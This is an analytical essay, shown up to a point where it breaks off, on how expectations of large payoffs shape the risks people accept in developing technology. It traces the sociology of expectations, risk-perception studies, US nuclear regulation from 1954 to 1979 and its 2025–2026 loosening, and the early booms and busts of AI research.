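# How expectations of transformative payoff shape risk tolerance in AI development

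## How promised benefits change the risks people accept

People accept danger from a technology partly because of the benefits they get from it. They can judge the benefits of cars, aeroplanes and vaccines from long experience. When a technology is still in the laboratory, its backers can only describe the benefits, and everyone else has to decide how much danger to accept based on that description. Risk tolerance is the probability and size of harm that a person, company or state will accept for an expected benefit. Their statements and actions are the evidence for it.

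A current example is OpenAI's February 2023 essay *Planning for AGI and Beyond*. OpenAI defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI systems that are generally smarter than humans. It promised abundance, faster global economic growth and new scientific knowledge. It also warned of misuse, drastic accidents and social disruption, and said it would operate as if the risks were existential. Even so, the company thought stopping development forever was neither possible nor desirable "because the upside of AGI is so great".

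A transformative payoff is a benefit large enough to change society as a whole, such as the defeat of most diseases or a several-fold rise in economic growth. It is unclear whether expecting such a payoff makes people accept more danger than they otherwise would, or how it would do so. The idea that people will risk more for a prize of that size sounds like common sense, and the heads of several AI companies have argued for it in essays. But a company with impatient investors and a close rival might build the same system at the same speed even if it expected much smaller benefits.

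### From promise to requirement

The sociology of expectations is the study of how statements about a technology's future shape funding, careers, rules and research in the present. Its founders mostly studied how new fields win funding and allies. They treated danger as a side issue, so anyone who uses their work to explain risk tolerance has to infer part of the connection.

The central idea goes back to Van Lente's doctoral thesis, *Promising technology* (1993), which argued that promises turn into requirements. He traced this process in a research project at the chemicals company Akzo, in the growth of membrane technology as a field, and in the worldwide race for high-definition television. The membrane case is the most useful of these because it starts with almost nothing except talk.

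A membrane in this sense is a thin barrier that lets some molecules through and holds others back. Chemists and engineers had used membranes for separate jobs, such as desalinating water and cleaning blood in dialysis, without thinking of themselves as members of one field. Van Lente and Arie Rip, in *The Rise of Membrane Technology* (1998), traced how "membrane technology" became a single thing with a single future. In outline:

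1. Advocates made a general promise. Membranes would separate substances more cheaply and with less energy than older methods, in one industry after another. At this point the field existed mostly as a phrase.
2. Funders took up the promise. The Dutch government set up a research programme on membranes in the 1980s, and firms and university groups had to decide where they stood on it.
3. The people who took the money also took on an obligation. "Membranes could do this" became "membrane researchers must do this", with specifications and milestones.
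4. Sponsors compared results with the milestones. A shortfall could raise doubts, but it could also become a reason for more work, and then the advocates restated the promise and everyone went round again.

This is the promise-requirement cycle, in which a promise becomes a target that its makers have to meet once people accept and fund it. The case alone is not evidence about risk, because nobody accepted a grave danger to get better filters. But it suggests that funding can change how a laboratory's caution is judged, so that slowing down to look for hazards, which would have seemed careful before the money arrived, is treated as falling behind schedule.

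Membranes began as what this literature would call a promissory technology, one that people support mainly for what they expect it to do, before anyone has shown that it is useful. By the early 2000s scholars had many other such technologies to study, and in 2002 some of them set up a research group that, according to the Expectations Network's *About the network*, draws on sociology, economics and innovation studies. Brown and Michael (2003), in *A Sociology of Expectations*, gave the field its method by proposing to study what people do with forecasts instead of making forecasts. Borup, Brown and colleagues (2006) drew the work together in *The sociology of expectations in science and technology*, an editorial for a journal issue on the subject.

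Whole countries can hold expectations too. Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim use the term sociotechnical imaginary for a shared, publicly performed vision of a desirable future that people hope to reach through science and technology. Their paper *Containing the Atom* (2009) compares nuclear power in the United States and South Korea. American officials presented the state as the responsible regulator of a technology that might escape control, while South Korean officials presented nuclear power as a means of national development. The two governments then responded very differently to the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. Reactors posed similar physical dangers in both countries, so the comparison is some evidence that a shared vision of a technology affects what people do about its hazards. But the paper compares only two countries, and they also differed in many other ways.

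### Urgency and the ethics of stopping

Imaginaries define which futures are desirable, and Joly (2010), in *On the economics of techno-scientific promises*, adds an account of why anyone should hurry to reach them. He argues that a promise needs legitimacy, meaning good reasons for people to give up their other options, and credibility, meaning grounds for thinking that the promisers can deliver. Legitimacy comes largely from the problem that the technology is meant to solve, and a more urgent problem makes the promise more attractive. Credibility comes from specialists' support and from talk of technological "laws" such as Moore's law, the long-running growth in the number of transistors on a chip. Describing progress as a law also makes objecting to it seem pointless.

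Joly quotes a strong version of the argument from the US Under Secretary of Commerce for Technology. At a conference held by the insurer Swiss Re in December 2004, he said that nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the molecular scale, might feed the hungry, make the blind see, eradicate diseases and lengthen life. He then asked, "how can a choice to halt be anything other than unethical?"

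OpenAI made the same kind of argument in 2023. Both arguments compare the whole hoped-for benefit with a complete halt, and almost any large benefit wins that comparison. But most disputes about safety concern something smaller, such as another year of testing or a ban on one use. In those disputes, the right comparison is between the danger a delay would avoid and the benefit it would postpone. A transformative payoff can still outweigh the danger, since delaying a cure by a year means more deaths, but showing this requires numbers for the delay, and the Under Secretary gave none.

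French campaigners faced a sharper version of this argument when they opposed a maize genetically modified to produce gastric lipase, an enzyme for treating cystic fibrosis. Their opponents accused them of standing between sick children and a treatment. According to Joly, it later emerged that other sources of the treatment existed and that contamination by pollen deserved serious attention. The promise of a treatment had made the objectors look cruel, and for a while people had trouble discussing the separate question of whether the maize was dangerous.

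Promoters also tend to tell investors and patent offices that a technology is radically new, while assuring people worried about safety that it is nothing unusual, arguing that farmers have always altered the genes of crops. A regulator needs one answer, because if the technology is as new as investors are told, the long safety record comes from a different technology.

There is a serious case for exaggerating benefits. Joly himself grants that new technologies start out worse than the ones they compete with, and that options nobody supports early are lost. The economist Albert Hirschman went further in 1967 with his idea of the Hiding Hand. He argued that people who underestimate a project's difficulties, or overrate its benefits, take on projects that caution would have ruled out, and then discover they have the ingenuity to solve the problems. Some good projects surely did start this way.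 But the argument assumes that problems appear while someone can still fix them, which is reasonable for a dam that goes over budget but not for the release of something that spreads.

### Hype, disappointment and the certainty trough

The extra risk that inflated expectations encourage might be temporary if those expectations always came down again. Many people in business believe something like this. In the late 1990s the consultancy Gartner began to publish its hype cycle, a curve on which interest in a technology rises sharply to a peak, drops into a "trough of disillusionment" and then climbs slowly as working products appear. Van Lente, Spitters and Peine point out in *Comparing technological hype cycles* that consultancies offer such models to clients as a guide to when to invest.

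*Hope Against Hype* (Brown, 2003) borrows van Lente's explanation of why high expectations for a technology can collapse so suddenly. Advocates cannot sound doubtful once others depend on them, so they promote the technology more as its problems get worse. Eventually the effort becomes too great, they stop, and people start blaming each other.

Scholars of expectations have nonetheless criticized the hype curve. Borup and colleagues objected that it is too linear, because people keep changing a technology as they use it and may end up with a different one. Brown and Michael found the reasoning circular, since observers call a technology young because expectations are high, then explain the high expectations by its youth. Joly's objection, the most relevant to risk, is that if disappointment is a natural phase, nobody has to answer for the promises that led to it.

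The effects of hype also vary a good deal, and big promises are neither necessary for progress nor sure to speed it up. Bakker and Budde, in *Technological hype and disappointment*, found that excitement about hydrogen fuel cells pushed companies to stop waiting for one another and start racing. But *Dual dynamics of promises and waiting games* reports that in two areas of nanotechnology, vague, sweeping promises impressed policymakers while companies held back, because nobody had said what customers would want. Gardner, Samuel and Williams, in *Sociology of low expectations*, described a clinical team that offered deep brain stimulation to children, and found that the team's modest and uncertain hopes gave the work momentum.

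Risk tolerance depends less on the shape of the hype curve than on what expectations and precautions remain after the disappointment. A correction is a lasting fall in the expected benefit, or a lasting rise in the care taken, after evidence, harm or disappointment. Entrenchment occurs when an expectation survives contrary evidence because institutions, investments or laws have come to depend on it. A correction is not guaranteed, partly because the people who make promises often don't bear the losses when those promises fail. Brown and Michael note that entrepreneurs can profit at once from a rise in share prices, while investors, patients and public bodies bear the later failure. US law also gives companies some protection through a 1995 statute that provides a "safe harbor" for forward-looking statements. Brown reproduces a January 2000 press release about the gene-sequencing business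 Celera Genomics that invokes this provision. Below the news, the release lists among Celera's risks that its business plan had no precedent.

In *Inventing Accuracy*, a 1990 study of missile guidance, the sociologist Donald MacKenzie proposed that people's certainty about a technology's promises depends on how far they are from its development. The people who build and test it have doubts because they know how untidy the tests are. People far outside, or committed to a rival technology, have doubts of a different kind. The most certain are the managers, officials and users in between, who are loyal to the technology but do not see the laboratory work. MacKenzie called this pattern the certainty trough, because uncertainty is lowest in the middle.

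Brown and Michael applied the idea to xenotransplantation, the transplanting of animal organs and tissues into people. In the early 1990s genetic engineers hoped to make pig organs that a human immune system would tolerate, and one British company expected to start clinical trials in 1996. Years later a government regulator remembered believing that researchers "just had to get over hyperacute rejection", the immediate immune attack on a foreign organ, and the rest would be easy. Because everybody expected whole-organ transplants, the regulatory committee included a transplant surgeon but no neurologists, although animal cells might also have been useful in the brain.

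Bench scientists do not always sound doubtful. Brown and Michael argue that scientists who are raising money become users of their own results and talk like users. They also found that the trough had narrowed, because few people were still certain about pig organs by the time of the interviews. Losing that certainty did not always make people cautious about the next technology. A biotechnology researcher expected stem cells to hit the "same brick walls", but a kidney surgeon who had lived through the disappointment thought stem cells would face fewer obstacles, since putting a pig kidney into a human was unnatural in the first place.

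The evidence is a few interviews with people looking back on a failure, and the two sociologists warn that people revise their memories of old expectations to fit the outcome, so I would not rely on the details. But if the trough is roughly right, it matters a lot for risk, because ministers, funders and senior managers are in it, and they often decide how much danger is acceptable.

### What surveys and experiments found

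In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), Chauncey Starr, an engineer at the University of California, Los Angeles, tried to estimate from American statistics how much risk people accept for a given benefit. He measured risk in deaths per hour of exposure. He measured the benefit of a voluntary activity by what people spent on it, and the benefit of an involuntary one by what it added to their income. Accepted risk rose with roughly the third power of the benefit. Taken literally, this means people would accept eight times the risk for twice the benefit. Starr wrote that the benefits could be "real or imagined", so his estimate also bears on promised benefits. He also found that people accepted about a thousand times more risk from activities they chose than from those they did not.

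Starr's argument is weak where it assumes that Americans had agreed to a death rate because they lived with it. Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues tested this assumption in *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (1978) by asking people. Their 76 participants, members of the League of Women Voters in Eugene, Oregon, and their spouses, numerically rated 30 activities and technologies, from vaccination to handguns and nuclear power. Their ratings of existing risk and of benefit had little systematic relation to each other, and they thought most of the risks were too high. The level of risk they called acceptable did rise with the benefit, though. So they agreed with Starr's principle but didn't think society was following it. Neither study provides good evidence for the exponent.

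Both studies treat risk and benefit as separate things that people weigh against each other, but *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* (2000), by Melissa Finucane and colleagues, suggests that people don't judge them separately. Students read short texts about nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives, each saying only that the benefit was high or low, or that the risk was high or low. They rated both risk and benefit before and after reading. Information about benefit alone tended to move the rating of risk in the opposite direction. Students who learned that a technology was more useful than they had thought also tended to rate it as safer, though the text had told them nothing about safety. In a companion experiment, time pressure strengthened the link between high benefit and low risk. Finucane and colleagues concluded that people base both ratings on a general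 good or bad feeling about the technology. The experiments show a tendency, with exceptions, and students rating technologies on scales are in a very different position from a licensing board.

For AI, the best evidence so far is correlational. Philipp Brauner and colleagues, in *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), asked 1,100 people in Germany about 71 possible developments, including AI in medicine, politics and war. Participants expected many of them to happen and saw high risks and limited benefits. Across the 71 topics, perceived benefit predicted people's overall judgement of a development more strongly than perceived risk did (standardised weights of 0.71 and −0.50). Together the two accounted for about 96% of the variation in the topics' average ratings, but individuals' judgements are much harder to predict. This kind of survey also can't show whether a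 new promise would change anyone's mind.

A 2025 survey by the Pew Research Center complicates the certainty trough. It found that 56% of AI experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. Working close to the technology evidently doesn't prevent optimism about it, though experts may still be unsure about their own experiments, since hope about the long run is different from confidence in a result.

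### Two effects and a test

A promised benefit can therefore raise people's tolerance for risk in two ways that are easy to confuse. It can make them accept a risk they see clearly, or make them think the risk is smaller.

Suppose an official approves a project whenever its benefit is greater than the probability of disaster times the loss. With a benefit of 10 and a loss of 100, the official will accept any probability below 10%, and so refuses a project whose probability they estimate at 15%. Advocates can reverse that decision by persuading the official that the benefit is really 20, which raises the limit to 20%. Their enthusiasm could also lower the official's estimate of the probability to 8%, which is below the original limit. If both happen, the promised benefit has been counted twice, because it has raised the risk the official will accept and lowered the risk the official sees.

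Accepting more risk for more benefit can be reasonable, as long as the benefit is well founded and the people in danger have some say. Lowering the estimate of a hazard because the benefits sound wonderful is a mistake, unless the benefit is itself a safety device. In historical records, people who knowingly accepted a risk for its benefits describe it as dangerous but worth it. If someone instead called it safe without new evidence about safety, that suggests they lowered their estimate because of the benefits.

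Past decisions were not experiments, so each case needs the same three questions:

- **Did the people who made the decision cite the promise?** A glowing press release is not enough. The promise has to turn up in the hearing, the licence, the statute or the internal argument.
- **Did they then loosen safety, timing or rules?** They might have accepted weaker evidence, an earlier date or a lower limit on liability. If they became stricter, the promise may have frightened them. Where regulators set their evidence standards or timing by expected benefits more than by demonstrated ones, the result is promissory regulation.
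- **Would profit, rivalry or ignorance explain the decision as well?** The most telling evidence is a case where the promise changed and the other pressures did not.

Xenotransplantation offers mixed evidence that promised benefits lead people to accept more risk. Brown reports that researchers and their backers used very optimistic expectations to justify experiments on primates that ranked among the most severe British law allowed. One member of the regulatory authority said that people underplayed the harm to macaques and that the potential benefits were "grossly overestimated". But officials weighed the harms and benefits within the existing rules, and they did not extend the same tolerance to risks for human patients. In a 1997 report, a government advisory group led by the lawyer Ian Kennedy judged the evidence insufficient for human trials.

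Money partly explains why people backed the work, apart from its promised benefits. A researcher told Brown and Michael that drug companies saw a huge market in the immunosuppressants that transplant patients would need, which explains their investment. Money is a weaker explanation for the officials' support, since they had no drugs to sell, but they were far from the laboratory and may have acted out of ignorance. Novartis, which funded Imutran, the British firm at the centre of the work, was the first to pull back. It withdrew its funding almost overnight, just as leaked reports alleged that negative findings had stayed hidden.

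## Nuclear power in the United States from 1954 to 1979

In 1954 Lewis Strauss, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), told science writers that "our children will enjoy in their homes electrical energy too cheap to meter". The AEC was in charge of American nuclear technology. In the same passage Strauss said he expected an end to famine and much longer lives. Critics of nuclear power have quoted him ever since as proof that the industry promised too much.

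Some of Strauss's defenders say he meant fusion, the joining of light atomic nuclei, which the AEC was then studying in secret. Every commercial reactor runs on fission, the splitting of heavy nuclei. Thomas Wellock, historian at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which later took over the AEC's safety work, reviewed Strauss's papers for the NRC's *Too Cheap to Meter* and found nothing to support this claim. Staff suggestions for the speech were about the fission programme. A few days after the speech, radio interviewers asked Strauss about power from "atomic piles", an old name for fission reactors, and he repeated the prediction.

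So Strauss probably did mean fission, but he had told the science writers that he was speaking for himself. The people who would have to sell the electricity disagreed with him. The president of one Ohio utility called the idea a myth because fuel made up only a small part of a customer's bill, and the trade magazine *Electrical World* called it a delusion.

Congress opened nuclear technology to private companies in 1954 mostly to keep ahead of other countries and to show that the atom had peaceful uses, according to *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010). Cheap electricity was a lesser reason for the government's hurry, since forecasters in the early 1950s saw no immediate need for reactors. AEC commissioner Thomas Murray warned of a "nuclear power race" that the Soviet Union might win. Rivalry is therefore an alternative to the promised benefits as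 an explanation for almost everything that followed.

### Promoter and regulator

The 1954 law required the AEC, which already made nuclear weapons, to encourage a nuclear industry and protect the public from its hazards. In 1955 another commissioner, Willard Libby, said his great fear was that "this great benefit to mankind will be killed aborning by unnecessary regulation". Officials cared about safety, not least because a bad accident could end the industry. But they licensed plants in two steps. A company could start building once the AEC had "reasonable assurance" that the plant would be safe, and it could leave some questions unresolved until it applied for an operating licence, when it would already have spent most of the money.

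In January 1956 a group of utilities led by Detroit Edison asked to build a fast breeder reactor, a design meant to produce more fuel than it uses, within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of outside experts, reported that it had too little information to be sure the reactor could run there without endangering the public. The Atomic Energy Commission granted a "conditional" permit anyway, by three votes to one. Commissioner Harold Vance conceded that the commission would not ordinarily grant a permit before it was satisfied about safety, but said that waiting "might delay a very important program".

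In the meeting where the decision was made, Vance gave the programme's importance as his reason for accepting weaker evidence. The link between promise and risk is rarely stated so plainly. He also thought the chances of solving the safety problems were very good, although engineers had little experience with breeders, so his hopes for the programme may have lowered his estimate of the danger as well.

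Political pressure had the same effect. Democrats in Congress wanted the government to build reactors itself, and Strauss needed to show that private companies were making progress. He had already told a congressional committee that he would attend the groundbreaking. The AEC then refused to give Michigan's governor a copy of the experts' report. In 1966, a loose piece of metal blocked the coolant and some of the reactor's fuel melted, but nobody was hurt.

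### Who would pay for a catastrophe

The companies were more cautious when their own money was at stake. In 1954 Francis McCune of General Electric told Congress that an accident might cost more than any contractor or insurer had. *Controlling the Atom* (Mazuzan and Walker, 1984) describes how insurance executives then studied the AEC's records and concluded that a catastrophe was unlikely but would be more serious than anything known in industry. Insurers pooled their resources and offered about $60 million of cover for each reactor, whereas no other American industry had been able to get more than $15 million.

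This was still not enough for the companies building reactors. McCune said General Electric would stop work on a plant it was building in Illinois unless the government covered the rest. The head of Consolidated Edison said his company would finish its reactor near New York but would not put fuel in it. Representative Chet Holifield said that firms which had campaigned for private nuclear power were "suddenly becoming a little coy".

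Congress also wanted to know how bad an accident could be. In March 1957, researchers at Brookhaven National Laboratory responded with the AEC's *Theoretical Possibilities and Consequences of Major Accidents in Large Nuclear Power Plants*, usually known as WASH-740. They imagined a reactor about 30 miles from a large city that produced 500 megawatts of heat and had run for 180 days, long enough to build up a large stock of radioactive material. In the worst case, half of that material escaped. Depending on the weather, they estimated that this would cause between zero and 3,400 deaths, up to 43,000 injuries, and between $500,000 and about $7 billion in property damage.

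The researchers had much less evidence for the probability of an accident. A few experts agreed to guess, and put the yearly chance of a major release at between one in 100,000 and one in a billion for each reactor. The researchers warned that these numbers had "no demonstrable basis in fact", but used the most pessimistic one in an example. With 100 reactors running, there would be an average of one such accident every 1,000 years. If it killed 3,000 people, the average would be three deaths a year, and an American's yearly risk of dying that way would be about one in 50 million. The yearly risk of dying in a car accident was about one in 5,000, but the comparison is reassuring only if the experts' guess was roughly right.

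Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in August 1957. It divided the cost of an accident at each reactor into layers:

- Private insurers paid the first $60 million.
- The federal government paid up to $500 million more.
- Above $560 million, neither the reactor's owner nor its manufacturers owed anything. Congress could vote more money for victims but did not have to.

The $500 million figure had no technical basis. James Ramey, a congressional staff director, suggested it because it was halfway between zero and a billion. AEC staff had wanted no limit, arguing that any figure would be arbitrary and might leave victims uncompensated, but Senator Clinton Anderson thought Congress would refuse to approve an unlimited amount. In Brookhaven's worst case, the guaranteed money would have covered about 8% of the property damage.

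The Act left the public with a risk that manufacturers and insurers had examined and declined. Supporters could fairly say that victims were better off with a $560 million fund than with a claim against a bankrupt utility. They could also say that there might have been no industry without the Act, but that defends it only if the industry was worth its true cost. Holifield worried that companies with less to lose would build closer to cities, and a similar problem recurs in proposals on AI liability.

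The Act also tightened some rules. Anderson was angry about the Detroit breeder, and he used the bill to make the safeguards committee permanent, make its reports public and require a public hearing on every reactor. The AEC disliked all three changes but accepted them because it wanted the insurance.

### Reactors outgrow experience

By 1962 the AEC was predicting that nuclear plants might provide half of the country's generating capacity by 2000. Only 14 were running or under construction, and none could compete with coal on cost. In 1963 General Electric offered to build the Oyster Creek plant in New Jersey for a fixed $66 million. The company expected to lose money but hoped to create a market. Westinghouse followed with fixed-price offers, and the two firms lost hundreds of millions of dollars before they stopped. Meanwhile the AEC chairman, Glenn Seaborg, told President Johnson that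 Oyster Creek was an "economic breakthrough".

Walker and Wellock give the orders that followed:

| Year | Reactors ordered | Share of all generating capacity ordered |
|---|---|---|
| 1965 | 4 | 17% |
| 1966 | 20 | 36% |
| 1967 | 31 | 49% |
| 1968 | 17 | 47% |

Ordinary commercial motives explain most of the boom. The fixed prices looked good to utilities, new connections between power grids made it easier to sell surplus electricity, and cities were complaining about coal smoke. A utility could order a reactor for these reasons without believing in a new age of abundance.

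Reactor designs grew larger quickly because manufacturers expected larger plants to produce cheaper power. They went from 500 megawatts of electricity to 800 and then 1,000, while operating experience was still limited to plants of about 200 megawatts or less. Before Oyster Creek started running in 1969, the Atomic Energy Commission had issued permits for 38 larger reactors. The commission's regulatory staff grew by about half between 1965 and 1970, while their caseload grew about sevenfold.

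Reactor fuel keeps producing heat after shutdown and can melt if it loses its cooling water. Engineers had relied on the containment building, a thick shell around the reactor, to hold whatever escaped, but in 1966 the safeguards committee recognized that molten fuel from a large reactor might burn through the floor. An AEC task force accepted in 1967 that containment could fail, so public safety now depended on emergency cooling systems that nobody had tested at anything close to full scale.

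The AEC also did not publish an update of WASH-740 that Congress had requested in 1964. A later chairman called the original report's casualty figures an "albatross around our necks". The new figures were worse because bigger reactors contained more radioactive material. According to the Environment & Society Portal's *The Brookhaven Report (WASH-740)*, the new worst case was 45,000 deaths and $17 billion in damage. Wellock (2021), in *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, recounts how the AEC looked for probabilities to make these figures less alarming. One contractor could say only that a major accident was no more likely than once in 500 years of reactor operation, which still allowed for two a year among 1,000 reactors. A second method gave odds between one in 100 million and one in 10 quadrillion. Staff decided that the estimates were useless.

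The grander promise again influenced how the AEC divided its research money. Seaborg wanted a working breeder reactor, which he said could provide "an essentially unlimited energy supply". The AEC took money from safety research on existing reactors, including a long-delayed test of emergency cooling, and spent it on breeders. Its own regulatory staff and the safeguards committee objected. Competition between manufacturers could explain the size of the new reactors, but it does not easily explain this decision.

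### Cooling tests and the end of the AEC

In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers in Idaho drained the water from a model reactor core nine inches long and turned on the emergency cooling. About 90% of the coolant ran out through the same break the water had drained from. A real core was 12 feet long and differed in other ways, so the experiment did not prove that full-size systems would fail, but it showed that engineers could not yet predict what would happen.

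The AEC withheld the results, even from the congressional committee that oversaw it, while it wrote interim rules. It feared that a public argument would slow licensing and endanger support for the breeder reactor. When the news came out, critics demanded that the 11 plants then in dispute shut down. The AEC agreed to hearings, which began in early 1972 and took 135 days over a year and a half. The final rule made small but important changes. The hearings did more damage to the AEC's reputation, because its own experts disagreed in public about whether the rules were good enough.

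In 1974 Congress split the AEC into one agency for energy research and development and another, the NRC, for safety. This was a lasting correction, since developers inside the same agency could no longer overrule the safety staff. But President Nixon had asked for a separate licensing agency after the Arab oil embargo partly because he hoped it would approve plants faster.

The new NRC inherited a study meant to replace WASH-740's guesses with calculated probabilities. Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and a team of nearly 60 traced how valves, pumps and power supplies might fail in combination. They concluded in 1975 that reactors were much less dangerous than fires, dam failures or air crashes. Reviewers found gaps in the data and unsound comparisons, and in January 1979 the NRC withdrew its full endorsement of the study's summary.

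On March 28, 1979, a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, and cooling water escaped. The control panel gave confusing readings, and the operators cut the emergency cooling to a trickle. About half of the core melted. About 144,000 people left the area over the next few days. The containment held, and fewer than 20 curies of radioactive iodine escaped, out of 66 million curies in the reactor. Researchers who followed the local population for two decades found no rise in cancer that they could attribute to the accident.

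Regulators had concentrated on breaks in large pipes, but the Three Mile Island accident began with a small fault that operators made worse. The NRC tightened operator training, stationed at least two inspectors at each plant and began to collect reports of minor failures systematically. It had missed similar malfunctions at other reactors. The accident made Rasmussen's method more credible, because his team had identified some of the weaknesses that contributed to it.

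### Safety rules, costs and coal

American utilities placed their last reactor orders of the period in 1978, the year before the accident at Three Mile Island, so the accident did not end the building boom. Utilities had planned for electricity demand to double about every ten years, but after the 1973 oil shock it grew less than half as fast. They cancelled coal plants as well as reactors. High interest rates also raised the cost of any project that took a decade to build.

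Safety rules raised costs. They forced some plants to run at lower temperatures, made builders redo finished work, and after 1979 held up licences for about a year. But General Electric and Westinghouse had lost heavily on fixed-price plants before the emergency-cooling hearings began, so nuclear power had never been as cheap as the early contracts implied. A 2020 study of reactor construction costs by Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues found that indirect expenses, such as supervising workers, made up more than half of the increase between 1976 and 1987. Some of that supervision existed to satisfy inspectors, so nobody can say exactly how much of the increase regulation caused. Regulation probably explains a good deal of the delay and added expense at half-built plants, but much less of why utilities stopped ordering new ones. The NRC licensed more than 40 reactors in the 1980s.

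There is a serious argument that the caution still went too far. Coal plants kill people through air pollution in normal operation, and a utility that gave up a reactor often burned coal instead. Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen estimated in 2013 that nuclear power had prevented about 1.8 million air-pollution deaths worldwide since 1971. On that reasoning, a rule that kept a safe reactor from replacing a coal plant caused deaths, which were harder to notice than deaths from a meltdown would have been.

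I think this is the best case against the regulators, and it rests on a measured benefit instead of a utopian one. For it to apply to a particular reactor, safety rules must have stopped the reactor and coal must have taken its place. A plant that a utility cancelled for lack of customers would not have saved anyone. The argument is strongest for finished or nearly finished plants, such as the Shoreham reactor on Long Island, which New York State kept from commercial operation by refusing to take part in evacuation planning.

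### A different vision, and a new promise

South Korea's first commercial reactor began operating in 1978, just as American orders stopped, and the country kept building after both Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. Jasanoff and Kim connect the difference to the two countries' sociotechnical imaginaries, their shared visions of a desirable future. Slides for a 2019 Nuclear Energy Agency workshop list runaway accidents as the main American image of nuclear risk and energy dependence as the Korean one. Waiting for another test can reduce the risk of an accident, but it prolongs energy dependence. Korea also had little fuel of its own, fast-growing demand and, until 1987, an authoritarian government, so its vision of nuclear power doesn't fully explain why it kept building.

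American policy has recently moved towards the second view. In Executive Order 14300, signed in May 2025, President Trump accused the NRC of guarding against remote risks while ignoring the harm caused by caution. The order set an 18-month limit for decisions on new reactors and listed AI among the energy-intensive industries they could supply. AI companies were already looking for electricity. In 2024 Microsoft agreed to buy 20 years of output from the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island. Its owner had closed the reactor in 2019 for economic reasons and now planned to restart it.

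The NRC has been rewriting its rules since then. *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (Patel, 2026) reported a 553-page proposal in July. In October the agency finalized a rule that lets companies support their applications with test data from government demonstration reactors. *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (Newsroom America, 2026) describes it as the first major change to reactor regulations completed under the order. A week later the agency finalized a schedule for contested hearings, with most to finish in about a year and the simplest in six months. *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (Newsroom America, 2026) notes that Congress had also asked for faster hearings in a 2024 law, before the order was issued.

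In November the NRC narrowed the work of the safeguards committee that had objected to the Detroit breeder and that Anderson had made permanent in 1957. The committee's reviews will now focus on safety-significant issues, including "truly novel or noteworthy" technologies, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026).

The deadlines are a form of promissory regulation, because expected benefits helped to set them. AI is only one of those benefits, alongside energy security and competition with other countries. The same is not clearly true of the standards of evidence. The NRC says that applicants must meet the same safety requirements in the new hearings as before, and regulators now have decades of experience with ordinary water-cooled reactors that Vance and his colleagues lacked. Quick approval of a familiar design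 may simply reflect that experience. Regulators have no such experience with new designs, so it matters who decides whether a design is new.

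## The AI booms of 1956 to 1993

Working reactors already existed when Strauss predicted cheap electricity in 1954. The first promises about artificial intelligence rested on much less existing technology. In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) suggested that ten men spend two months at Dartmouth College trying to make machines use language, form concepts and solve problems that only humans could solve. They expected "a significant advance" on at least one of these problems in a single summer. One of their seven topics was self-improvement, because they thought a truly intelligent machine would probably improve itself. Many people now consider self-improvement one of the main dangers of AI, but the four proposers mentioned no dangers.

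The economist Herbert Simon was more specific. In November 1957 he gave a banquet speech in Pittsburgh that he had written with the computer scientist Allen Newell, published as Simon and Newell (1958), *Heuristic Problem Solving*. He said the world already had machines that think, learn and create, and predicted that within ten years:

- a computer would be world chess champion, unless the rules barred it;
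- a computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem;
- a computer would write music that critics valued;
- most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of statements about them.

Simon admitted that successful programs were "still very few". One could tell the letter A from the letter O, and another, which he helped create, found proofs of theorems. Extracts in Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) show that he was extrapolating from the pace of research. The chess prediction came true in 1997, 30 years late, when IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov. Computers have since proved important theorems as well, so what Simon predicted was possible but took longer than he expected.

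When governments reviewed AI in these years, they asked whether it worked. A few people did write about danger, and *Expectations and Expertise in Artificial Intelligence* (Galanos, 2023), a doctoral thesis at the University of Edinburgh, collects some of their remarks. The mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in 1950 that automation could benefit humanity only if humanity survived long enough. In 1960 Minsky wrote that a programmer might set up an evolving system without understanding its limits, and so might not be fully responsible for what it did. The political theorist Langdon Winner later asked what would stop such a program from developing "a lethal edge".

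### Two reviews

The American government funded machine translation research partly to read Russian science. In 1947 the mathematician Warren Weaver had told Wiener that he thought of a Russian article as English written in a strange code. In 1966 a government committee, ALPAC, concluded that machines translated more slowly, less accurately and at greater cost than people, and that useful machine translation was not in sight. Funders lost confidence in the subject for about a decade.

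In Britain, the Science Research Council asked James Lighthill, an expert on fluid dynamics, to review the field. His 1973 report separated practical automation from computer models of the brain, and treated robot-building as a bridge between the two. He found that no part of the field had produced "the major impact that was then promised". The main technical reason he gave was the combinatorial explosion. A program that chooses among ten options at each step has 1,000 possible sequences to consider after three steps and 10 billion after ten, so a method that solves a small puzzle may be useless on a real problem.

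Lighthill's report led to leading British groups, including Edinburgh's, being nearly dismantled, and some researchers left for the United States. Disappointment and infighting both contributed. The council already knew that Edinburgh's senior researchers were quarrelling, and a scientist who had worked there told Galanos that Lighthill made clever use of their rivalries.

American researchers faced a different problem, a change in the rules for military funding. Newell recalled that in the 1960s his group told the Pentagon's research agency only in general terms how it would spend the agency's money. Then Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment, which limited military research funds to work with a direct military purpose. Some of the money would therefore have gone elsewhere even if AI researchers had met every deadline. The amendment also gave researchers a reason to look for military uses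 for their work, which may have brought AI closer to weapons.

### The race with Japan

The second boom relied on expert systems, programs that store a specialist's knowledge as rules and apply them to new cases. For example, a program could suggest a diagnosis from a patient's symptoms. In 1982 Japan's trade ministry began the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year, roughly $400 million effort to build computers that could reason from stored knowledge and converse with users.

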